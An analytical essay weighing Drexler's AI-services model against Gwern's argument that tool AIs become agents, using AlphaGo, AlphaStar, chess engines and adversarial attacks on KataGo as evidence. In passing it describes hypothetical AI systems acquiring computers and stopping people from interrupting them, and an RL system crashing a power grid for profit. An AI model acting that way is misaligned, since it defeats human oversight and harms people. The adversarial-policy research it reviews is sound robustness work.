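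Drexler concludes that standard reinforcement learning separates learning from acting, since the learning algorithm performs no actions and the trained agent doesn't learn from its own. This is true of each part of AlphaGo Zero but misleading about the whole system. The training system depended on games the player generated, and better moves produced better data. Gwern's claim that practice makes a system more capable is about this loop, and Drexler's analysis does not refute it. The analysis does show that developers can switch the loop off and keep the result, as with the player DeepMind had after 72 hours, which no longer needed the training system.

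The levels are also easier to keep apart in Go than in most work, because all the practice in Go can be simulated. Drexler accepts that developers can merge the levels. In what he calls an unpleasantly realistic example, someone connects a reinforcement learning system to the internet with read and write access, and rewards it for the net flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid to make them fall. It would be learning in the same world it acts in, without simulated practice first.

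### Why he expects broad ability to come from parts

At Drexler's 2018 talk, someone asked him whether his model was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers train a whole system on its final results without first training separate parts for separate tasks. He said yes, because reinforcement learning is a technique for developing systems that provide services.

Reinforcement learning does not have to produce agents. Drexler points out that researchers have used it to train the attention mechanisms of vision networks and to design network layouts. In layout design, the training system tries a layout, measures how well the resulting network performs, and uses the score to propose better ones. The final product might be a program that classifies photographs. So training a system by trial and error does not determine whether it is a tool or an agent.

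Drexler grants that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes that nobody can divide into identifiable skills. If such training scaled up to a system that could do everything, developers could not test its skills one by one. He doubts that it will scale that far, partly because it is unclear what the training would reward. A Go program has one measure of success. In his talk, Drexler imagines a general learner that has to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and he asks what reward function would cover them all and why anyone would consider them one task.

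Drexler also thinks that skills learned separately can be more reliable. A system that learns only from driving will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, though this is common in playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, trained on many kinds of scene, could help the driving system anticipate it. Drexler adds that researchers had found it hard to transfer learning even between similar games, so he sees little reason to expect an advantage from training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks.

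Engineering design is Drexler's most detailed example of how parts might work together. One part talks with the client and produces a rough description of what they want. Another turns this into technical specifications. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores the results, and it can store good designs. Drexler observes, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," so a general agent would have to do all of this too.

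The original AlphaGo had a similar structure on a small scale, with separate parts for suggesting moves (the policy network), judging positions and searching, and DeepMind could test the policy network by itself. But all the parts served a single task with a clear winner. Their success shows that combining separate parts works within Go, but not how well a chemistry service and a strategy service would work together.

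AlphaZero better illustrates Drexler's distinction between general learning and universal competence. DeepMind used the same learning method to produce strong players of Go, chess and shogi, but trained a separate player for each game. A learning method can therefore be much more general than anything it produces. Drexler expects the same of AI as a whole, with the general ability lying in the process that develops new systems. DeepMind's choice does not show that a single player trained on all three games would have been worse.

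### Where Drexler and Gwern agree

The AI services Drexler describes need not be narrow, though he can sound as if he is predicting that narrow tools will beat agents in the market. His favourite example is machine translation, which would benefit from knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives. He expects a translation service to learn a great deal about such subjects while its job remains translating text.

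Drexler also does not expect agents to disappear. At the talk, he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans in some way, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed towards goals. He gave autonomous cars as an example of a service that fits this description. AlphaGo also fits it during a match, since it looks ahead, responds to an opponent and is directed towards winning. Drexler sees agents as useful products of AI development, but he denies that the development itself needs a general, self-modifying agent at its centre.

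Gwern and Drexler agree on much. Both expect people to build agents because agents are useful, and both expect machines to take over decisions that must be made too quickly for people, although Drexler thinks leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves. Gwern counts the automatic design of neural networks among the choices that make a system more intelligent, and Drexler cites it as evidence that AI research is becoming automated. Drexler thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want one. He hopes that highly capable services will exist by then and help to contain it.

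Gwern and Drexler disagree about whether one system should make all these choices. Gwern thinks each extra choice a system makes can improve its performance, which gives developers a reason to hand it more of them. In Drexler's model, one service could select the training examples and another could test network designs, while the program people use only classifies photographs. The owner would still benefit from automating each choice.

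This is a good reply to Gwern's examples, because most of them show that good choices improve the result, but few show that one program must make all the choices. AlphaGo Zero fits the reply, since it did not choose its own network design or reward. But people, rather than automated services, made those choices, so its results cannot show how a set of such services would compare with a program that controlled its own design.

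### The objection that anything can be a service

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the most detailed objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He broadly agreed with most of the points in a separate summary of Drexler's report by Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field. He also accepted much of Drexler's forecast, and expected AI services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does nearly everything better than humans. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do.

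One of Ngo's complaints is that Drexler has replaced the fuzzy concept of AGI with a fuzzy concept of service. The word "service" is clear enough for present-day software, but may stop being clear as systems become more powerful. Ngo argues that Drexler's model works only if each service performs a specific, known task. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the whole brain would be a collection of services with all the usual dangers of an agent.

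Drexler's wording strengthens this complaint. He says that "comprehensive" in his model is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI, and that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. Those services include building AGI agents. If the model covers every possible capability by definition, no capability can count as evidence against it.

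Drexler's answer has to be the bounds on a service's result, time and resources, which do exclude some systems. The bounds on a Go program are easy to state. It chooses a legal move within the time on its clock, and its job ends with the game. But suppose a company hires an AI system to run its business for three months, then renews the contract every quarter for ten years. Each contract is bounded in time, but the system does much what an open-ended agent would do. To decide whether it is still a service in any useful sense, we would need to know what it remembers between contracts, what resources it may acquire, and whether it can influence the renewal. We can't settle these questions by calling it a service, and Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

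Ngo does credit the model with making people say which tasks they expect an AGI to perform. This is useful because it is hard to judge whether a system needs an open-ended mandate without knowing what it is supposed to do.

### The objection that a unified agent would do better

Ngo's main objection is that it becomes harder to make sure a service is safe as it becomes more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. AlphaGo avoids the first difficulty only because a program can be extremely good at Go without being able to do anything else.

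He uses his own post as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He does not see how separate services for understanding an idea, writing an essay and thinking about AI safety would share that impression. The final system might still contain modules, but he expects it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects with the others.

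The change from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero gives some support to Ngo's argument that services which need similar abilities will tend to merge. The first AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, which is how an engineer might naturally divide the problem. AlphaGo Zero merged the two and was much stronger. Both jobs depend on understanding the same position, so it makes sense for them to share what they learn. However, DeepMind changed other things at the same time, so AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over an earlier AlphaGo does not by itself show how much the merger helped.

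Drexler can accept a merger within Go, since one network for one game is still a bounded product. He also allows components to be deeply integrated while remaining distinct. His argument is about joining tasks as different as conversation and driving. Ngo replies that humans use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks and can pick up a new task quickly without retraining. If AI systems could do this, a single system might be cheaper and faster to use than a service that has to develop a new product for every new task. The game results do not settle this disagreement, because AlphaGo Zero only had to play Go.

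Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found much of Drexler's picture persuasive and gave the example of AlphaGo and Google Translate, two different programs that nobody has a reason to combine. He compared them with the car, the crane and the gun, which each do one thing that a human body does, but much better. But he had doubts about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People rely on common sense for these tasks, and they presumably have it because they know about thousands of different things. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work may need new kinds of AI, with a broad model of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but maintains that these would still be services and need not be agents.

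This reply weakens the reassurance that game-playing programs offered, because a system that learns during use lacks AlphaGo Zero's clear separation between training and use. Its task may still be limited, but developers cannot test it once and assume that it will stay the same.

Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train. Developers could let an AI teach itself in a simulated world, much as AlphaGo taught itself in simulated games. He thought this sounded a little like the evolution that produced humans, and that it might give the AI drives like an agent's. Ngo expects something similar, and adds that such systems, if people then used them as services, would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicts.

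Drexler had anticipated this worry. He accepts that learning in rich environments may be essential for general intelligence, and describes systems that already use something like curiosity to explore. But he argues that a system can learn an unlimited range of skills this way without acquiring anything like a human's life goals. He thinks people expect such skills and goals to go together because humans evolved under competition and learn as individuals. He still says that such training brings special risks, and mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with its users and making conversations as long as possible.

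AlphaGo is weak evidence on this question. It became superhuman at Go without any apparent goal beyond winning, which shows that self-play need not produce broader goals. But nothing outside the board could affect its reward, so its training did not reward such goals. Training in a simulated world with other agents, scarce resources and long projects might reward them, and evidence from Go cannot rule this out.

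Ngo argues that even a world of services could come to behave like an agent, because something has to choose which services to use for a new task and carry out complicated plans. An overseer that did this would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to work on one plan for a very long time, so it would be much harder to keep within bounds than the services it directs. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether a system made of separate services can compete.

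Ngo also expects pressure to remove the people who work between AI services. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The services might then merge into a system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

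## Does learning from one's own play beat learning from human games?

Drexler can accept that practice made AlphaGo superhuman and still deny that anyone needs an agent with an open-ended mandate, so how much practice contributed is a separate question. Gwern writes that the network trained to imitate human players was already at professional level, and that self-play raised it to superhuman level. DeepMind's two papers on AlphaGo contain enough measurements to check his claims.

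### What self-play added to the first AlphaGo

DeepMind spent about three weeks training the imitation network and one more day improving a copy of it by self-play. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues report that the improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original when both played without search. An 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one amateur rank, which the paper puts at about 230 points. That is a large gain for one day of training, but it is small compared with the gap of more than 800 points between Fan Hui and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

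The improved network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program of good amateur strength that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%. This comparison may overstate the benefit of self-play, because the earlier network was a different one and may have been worse at imitating human players.

The imitation network also started well below professional level. DeepMind removed parts of AlphaGo and rated what was left:

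| What AlphaGo used | Part that came from self-play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone, without search | none | 1,517 |
| Search with the policy network and fast play-outs | none | 2,416 |
| Search with the policy network and value network | value network | 2,177 |
| Search with the value network and fast play-outs | value network | 2,077 |
| Search with all three | value network | 2,890 |

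On the same scale, the professional Fan Hui was rated 2,908, and Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, was rated 1,929. The imitation network alone was therefore about 1,400 points below Fan Hui. With search and play-outs but nothing learned from self-play, AlphaGo would have scored about 6% against him. Adding the value network raised it to his level.

In 2015, self-play took AlphaGo from strong amateur to professional, one level below where Gwern places the change. The next step, to the program that beat Lee Sedol, fits his description better. DeepMind repeatedly retrained the value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself. It also made both networks larger and trained them for longer, so the papers don't show how much of that step came from self-play.

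In the same table, removing the value network lowers AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, while removing the policy network that had learned from human games lowers it by 813, even though a simpler move predictor took its place. When AlphaGo had only one way to judge positions, it did better with play-outs, which imitate human moves, than with the value network. These losses can't simply be added up, because each part's effect depends on which other parts are present. Still, human games supplied more of the first AlphaGo's strength than self-play did, which makes it hard to describe them as only a starting point.

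### Why the weaker network gave the search better suggestions

The self-play network was the better player, but DeepMind used the imitation network to suggest moves during the search because AlphaGo won more games that way. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning trains a network to pick the single best one.

The rule that steers the search shows why variety could matter. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

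Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) = k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. U(a) is a bonus for exploring. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigned to the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and k is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

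Suppose that move A looks natural and averages 0.3, and that B is better but hard to see. Suppose also that k is 1, an untried move's average counts as zero, and there are no other moves to consider. If the policy network gives A 50% and B 30%, the search tries B after three simulations of A. If a more confident network gives A 95% and B 1%, the search runs more than 1,000 simulations of A before it tries B. The confident network might win more games by itself, since A is usually a decent move, but it guides the search poorly because the search can't find out that B is better without trying it.

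This explanation is plausible, though the paper doesn't test it. The paper does show that a stronger player isn't always a more useful source of suggestions.

### Why the value network needed new games

Gwern's best example from the first AlphaGo is the value network, which mostly memorised results when DeepMind trained it on complete human games. Its error, measured as the average squared difference between its estimate and the actual result, was 0.19 on the positions it had learned from and 0.37 on new ones. When DeepMind instead trained it on positions from separate self-play games, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

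Those extra games helped in two ways. First, they made the training positions independent, since no two took their result from the same game. An imitation network could have done the same by playing millions of games against itself, without any learning from reward. Second, the games were better training data. Silver and colleagues report that a value network trained on the self-play network's games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation network's games, but they don't say by how much.

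A year later DeepMind found a way to learn position values from human games. It trained one network to predict both the move and the winner, and gave errors in predicting the winner a hundredth of the usual weight. On the same collection of human games, those errors were 0.177 on positions used in training and 0.185 on new ones, so the network memorised very little. Self-play was the first solution DeepMind found, but human games held more information about who was winning than the 2016 result suggested.

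### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

AlphaGo Zero's network learned by copying its own search. The training loop has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The best network so far plays games against itself, with a search before each move. For every position the program records how the search divided its simulations among the moves and, once the game ends, who won.
2. The training code draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts a network's weights to agree better with those records.
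3. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The measure of disagreement in the second part is the loss function, which training tries to make small. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues define it for each position as

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. p(a) is the probability the network gives move *a*, and π(a) is the probability the search assigns it, based on how often the search tried the move. Σ means the sum over all legal moves. θ is the set of all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The last term multiplies that sum by a small constant c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. This term discourages extreme weights and so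 makes memorising harder.

A made-up position with three legal moves shows one pass through the loop. The network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, and estimates the result at 0.2, a slight advantage. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A nine times with an average result of 0.1, B six times with an average of 0.4, and C once with a result of −0.2. With k set to 1, the exploration bonuses are 0.24, 0.17 and 0.20. Adding each bonus to the move's average result gives 0.34 for A, 0.57 for B and zero for C. B has the highest total, so the next simulation tries it.

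Suppose the search stops after 100 simulations, with 20 for A, 75 for B and 5 for C. Early in a game AlphaGo Zero uses these shares directly, so π is 20%, 75% and 5%. The program later wins the game, so z is 1. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The move part, using natural logarithms, is 1.12. It is large because the network gave only 30% to B, which received the most simulations. Without the weight penalty, the total loss is 1.76.

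Training now adjusts the network to reduce this loss. The network computes a raw score for each move and turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's score is p(a) − π(a), and with respect to v it is −2(z − v). If training could change these outputs directly and subtracted a quarter of each slope, A's score would fall by 0.10, B's would rise by 0.11 and C's would fall by 0.01, making the probabilities 56%, 34% and 10%. The estimate v would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the loss would drop to about 1.19. Real training changes the weights, which every position shares, in much smaller steps averaged over 2,048 positions. The next time AlphaGo Zero reaches a similar position, its search starts with a higher probability for B and can spend more of its simulations on the moves that follow B.

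If the program had lost this game, v would have moved towards −1, but the move probabilities would still have shifted towards B. In the self-play stage of the first AlphaGo, by contrast, a loss made every move the network had played less probable. In AlphaGo Zero, the result affects the choice of move indirectly, by improving the estimates of v that guide later searches. The network learns most of what it knows about moves from looking ahead, which the program can do only because it has the exact rules of Go. "Learning from outcomes" is therefore a loose description of how AlphaGo Zero learns.

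A system that learns by copying its own search could settle into a narrow style and stop discovering new moves. The first AlphaGo got variety from human players, but AlphaGo Zero needed an artificial source, so DeepMind mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program also picked moves at random in proportion to their share of simulations, instead of always playing the move with the most.

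### The same network with two teachers

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the program that beat Lee Sedol is poor evidence about human data because the two programs also had different networks. DeepMind measured the effect of network design by training four kinds of network on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a newer design, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, which supports Ngo's argument about merging. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain from merging mainly to a shared representation that serves both purposes. In DeepMind's later tournament, the largest AlphaGo Zero rated about 1,450 points above the Lee Sedol version. Better network design may account for a large part of that lead, though gains from separate tests can't simply be subtracted from it.

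The better test compares two players that share a network design but learn from different games. DeepMind trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from KGS and gave it the same kind of search. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned from its own games, overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours.

The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate collection of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the move played in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days. In 2016, by contrast, better prediction of human moves had gone with better play. Among imitation networks of different sizes, the share of games won against a fixed opponent rose from 36% to 67% as accuracy rose from 54.6% to 55.9%. Copying people more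 accurately helps a program that makes more mistakes than they do, but once it plays better than they do, some of its disagreements with them are improvements.

The text of the AlphaGo Zero paper says the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but the error figures at the end of the paper contradict this. The human-trained network had an error of 0.207, while AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games in training, had a lower error of 0.177.

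This is good evidence for Gwern's position, though the two networks' training data differed in more than its source. The KGS collection held about 160,000 games by strong amateurs, and in over a third of them the stronger player had a handicap. AlphaGo Zero had 4.9 million games, which improved as training went on. Each human example also gave only the move played, while the search rated every move. DeepMind could have separated these effects by labelling positions from human games with the search's recommendations, but the paper reports no such test. Some of the advantage might therefore come from search and the number of games rather than from self-play itself.

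A Go program can start from human games and still become superhuman. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals, first learned to imitate human games and then trained with the same reinforcement learning method as AlphaGo Zero. Master later lost to AlphaGo Zero, but its start from human games may not be the reason, because it also used hand-written features and play-outs. Go programs that only imitate humans do play much worse than those that learn from their own play.

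### StarCraft, where imitation stayed

DeepMind could not start from random moves in every game. In 2019 its program AlphaStar reached the top level of human play in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. According to a *Nature* paper by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, a version trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84% of players. After further reinforcement learning, the final version ranked above 99.8%.

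Practice helped a great deal here too, as Gwern would expect. But AlphaStar's reinforcement learning began from the imitation network, and a penalty kept the program from drifting too far from human behaviour. The researchers found that this use of human data was critical to good performance. In Go, even random play produces a winner within a few hundred moves, so a program can learn something from terrible games. A StarCraft player has to make thousands of sensible decisions to build an economy before an army can win anything, and random play hardly ever produces such a sequence. Human games let AlphaStar practise within a range of reasonable play.

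AlphaStar also departed from simple self-play. DeepMind had noticed that a program can learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one, much as a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors ends up losing to rock again. DeepMind therefore trained a league of players, including some called exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main players rather than to play StarCraft well in general. The use of a league suggests that ordinary self-play had not fixed every weakness.

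### An opponent that loses to amateurs and beats KataGo

In Go, AlphaGo Zero had seemed to avoid this problem. Silver and colleagues describe its progress as smooth, without the cycles or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) checked more directly by training opponents solely to beat KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

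The researchers trained an opponent, or adversary, that began with random weights and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to copy it. In ordinary self-play, a program searching ahead uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, which required access to a running copy of KataGo but not to its weights. So that the adversary had a chance of winning early on, the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, with more search, as it improved.

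The first adversary used 0.13% of the computation that went into training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules that KataGo was trained under give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the area were settled, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

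Because one could dismiss this as a dispute over scoring, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing no longer affected the result. The patch left KataGo about as strong as before. They then trained another adversary, which found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

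Using the ring trick, the adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to be much stronger than the best humans, the adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%). At ten million simulations per move, the adversary won 72%, so more search helped KataGo but did not make it safe. The whole attack used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, which is a small amount for beating a superhuman player but still substantial.

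The adversary beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they place all players on one line. A score of 95.7% against KataGo would put the adversary about 540 points above it, while losses to amateurs would put the adversary far below. DeepMind's published ratings measure strength against the opponents in the tournament, mostly other programs of the same family, so we can't use them to bound how well a determined opponent could do.

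The ring trick that beat KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.

### Which gaps self-play closes

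Gwern expected exploration or training against adversaries to force an agent into positions that human records lack, such as ladders. But AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders. Engineers gave the first AlphaGo a hand-coded input marking the moves that would successfully start or escape a ladder, and KataGo has a similar input, although it learns by self-play.

The ring trick shows that self-play has a form of the weakness that Gwern objects to in human data. KataGo would lose games by making mistakes that its training opponents could easily exploit, and so would learn to avoid them. But those opponents were versions of KataGo, and their training did little to encourage exploring a strategy that loses to almost everyone else. Idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops long before it has covered Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions.

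Gwern could point out that he mentioned training against adversaries, and that the adversary found the trick by playing and learning from the results. Nobody found it by studying a fixed set of records. This supports his view that acting is a powerful way to learn. It also means that the agent that learns about a weakness may be the attacker.

The obvious repair is to train KataGo against the attack. Its developers added adversarial training and announced that the program should be partly resistant to ring attacks, but Wang and colleagues still found the underlying weakness in versions trained to resist it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, studied three defences. One added hand-made positions with dangerous rings to the training games. Another alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's usual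 kind of network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring attack.

This kind of failure should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact, practice games need only computing time, and the developers knew which weakness they were trying to remove. Yet KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning that any ring can die, a principle that a beginner could probably apply after one explanation.

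These attacks don't show that imitating human games works better. They targeted programs that had learned by self-play, and a program trained on human games might fall for rings just as readily, since rings are rare in human games too. Amateurs beat the adversary because they understand when stones are in danger, but a network can predict amateurs' moves in ordinary positions without learning to recognize that danger. Gwern's claim holds for average strength, since AlphaGo Zero overtook its human-trained counterpart in a day. But self-play also leaves weaknesses in rare positions that an opponent can deliberately bring about, and in Go, finding them took an opponent trained to look for them.

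## Does a trained system need to act for itself?

Learning from its own games made AlphaGo Zero stronger than a similar network trained on human games, but Gwern's prediction is about the systems people will use after training. A program may need to play millions of games to learn Go but not need to act for itself afterwards.

In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, read the program's moves from a screen and played them on the board. AlphaGo was still an agent, because Huang had no say in the moves. If he had been free to refuse them but had accepted them all, AlphaGo would have been a tool and would have played just as well. In Go, a person with the final say weakens the program only by overruling good moves or using up time on the clock.

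A person could approve every move AlphaGo makes in a match, but not every move played in training. If a person needs ten seconds to review each move, approving AlphaGo's 75 moves in a typical 150-move game would take less than 13 minutes of the two hours each player had in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero's first 72 hours of training produced 4.9 million games, or roughly 735 million moves. Approving those at the same pace would take one person more than 230 years.

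### Playing without search

DeepMind also measured how much AlphaGo Zero depends on looking ahead after training. In a tournament among programs, with five seconds per move, the largest AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. Its network also played without search, choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, and rated 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui rated 3,144 with search, so the network alone would be expected to score about 37% against it.

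So without searching ahead, the network could play at about the level of a program that had beaten a professional. The first AlphaGo's imitation network was rated only 1,517 without search, on a roughly comparable scale. Part of the improvement came from a better network design, but much of it must have come from the network learning to copy its own search.

AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 Elo points without search, but the search moves stones only in the computer's memory, and a tool can do that before it prints its advice. The loss is therefore not evidence that a finished system has to act. It matters to the argument about tools because some critics of tools think the search itself is the dangerous part. Their objection would matter less if a system could stay nearly as strong without search.

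Good judgement replaces some search. When AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines, it won 28 and lost none. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero's network picked out the promising moves so well that it needed to examine far fewer positions, though 80,000 a second is still a great deal of search.

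### Chess from a fixed set of answers

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove the search altogether in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They took positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a chess website, and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable weights to reproduce these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To choose a move, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It doesn't consider the opponent's replies one by one, and it never played a game during training.

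The network reached a very strong rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports both figures and calls such networks master-level, since the evidence for "grandmaster" is thin. Full engines remain well ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so the exact gap between them and the network's ratings means little.

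The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained looks like a counterexample to Gwern, but it did not have to act because other programs had already done so. It learned by supervised learning from a fixed dataset, as his tools do, and it plays chess better than almost everyone. The labels in that dataset came from Stockfish, which finds its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. Stockfish's developers had trained its evaluation partly on data from Leela's self-play.

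The same is true of newer networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* starts from a network that Leela's developers trained to imitate the search in self-play games. It's the strongest of the chess networks that play almost without search, yet the paper argues that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. In 2016, DeepMind found a similar mismatch between guiding a search and playing without one, when its stronger network gave AlphaGo's search worse suggestions than the weaker one did.

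These results are encouraging but limited for someone who wants to use tool AI. Developers can let one system practise in a simulation and then train a second system on the results. They need to release only the second, which can be a pure adviser. This fits Drexler's separation of learning from competence. But the method requires a teacher that is already very good, and outside games there is often no equivalent of Stockfish to supply 15 billion reliable answers. The chess results are consistent with Gwern's claim about training, but they don't support his claim that people will have to use agents.

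### Engines as advisers

Players of Go and chess have used superhuman programs as advisers for years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made before in such positions, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

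Comparing the periods before and after AlphaGo can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though it is hard to think of a more likely cause. Using a program to judge the moves is a bigger problem, because it rates moves highly when they resemble its own. A professional who memorised the openings it rates highest would seem to make better decisions without understanding the game any better.

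Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested more directly whether people can understand what AlphaZero learned. They extracted patterns from its network that appeared to go beyond existing human chess knowledge and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four improved. Four players are too few to show how much others would learn, but the study shows that some of what AlphaZero discovered by self-play can be passed on to people as advice.

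These players wanted to become better themselves, and an agent that played for them could not help with that. Gwern assumes that people want results, and for many purposes he is right. A company that wants the strongest possible chess moves does not need a grandmaster to approve them, and in Gwern's history of human-engine chess teams, the people gradually began to do more harm than good. The value of a human check depends on how often the person is right when they disagree with the machine, and on what is at stake.

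Suppose a system recommends 1,000 actions, and ten of them would do serious harm. A reviewer stops eight of the ten but also blocks 50 of the 990 good ones. The review is worth having if preventing one harmful action is worth more than about six good ones. If the reviewer catches only one of the ten and still blocks 50 good actions, preventing that one has to be worth more than all 50. In chess, a bad move can at worst lose one game, so a reviewer who is much weaker than the engine isn't worth having. An action that could bankrupt a company may justify even a poor reviewer.

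A weaker player can also know something a stronger program has missed. An expert who knew about the ring attack on KataGo could have overruled the program before it lost its stones, even though KataGo plays much better on average. Human approval is most useful where the person's mistakes differ from the machine's, and an overall rating does not show where those differences are.

### The search inside the adviser

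Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers usually write software that follows a method they have already worked out. When they can't work out a method, he expects them to specify what would count as a solution and let the software search for one. The search may return something that meets the specification but is nothing like what the user wanted, though a person might still catch that before acting on it.

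Bostrom's second worry is that the search for an answer could itself cause harm. A very capable program may need to plan its own work by deciding which possibilities to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. Its best plan could begin with acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting it. If the program carries out that plan, the harm happens before people have an answer to approve.

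AlphaGo's search also directs its own computation, but only through a fixed formula for choosing which move to examine next. Getting a larger computer is not among its options. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that a search can be superhuman within a narrow set of options that includes no dangerous plans. This doesn't tell us about the programs Bostrom had in mind, which search among plans for a laboratory or a government.

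Gwern repeats Bostrom's objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and says he thought it was mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained to predict text, yet it was surprisingly good at imitating people pursuing goals. A system that only predicts can thus learn a lot about how to act.

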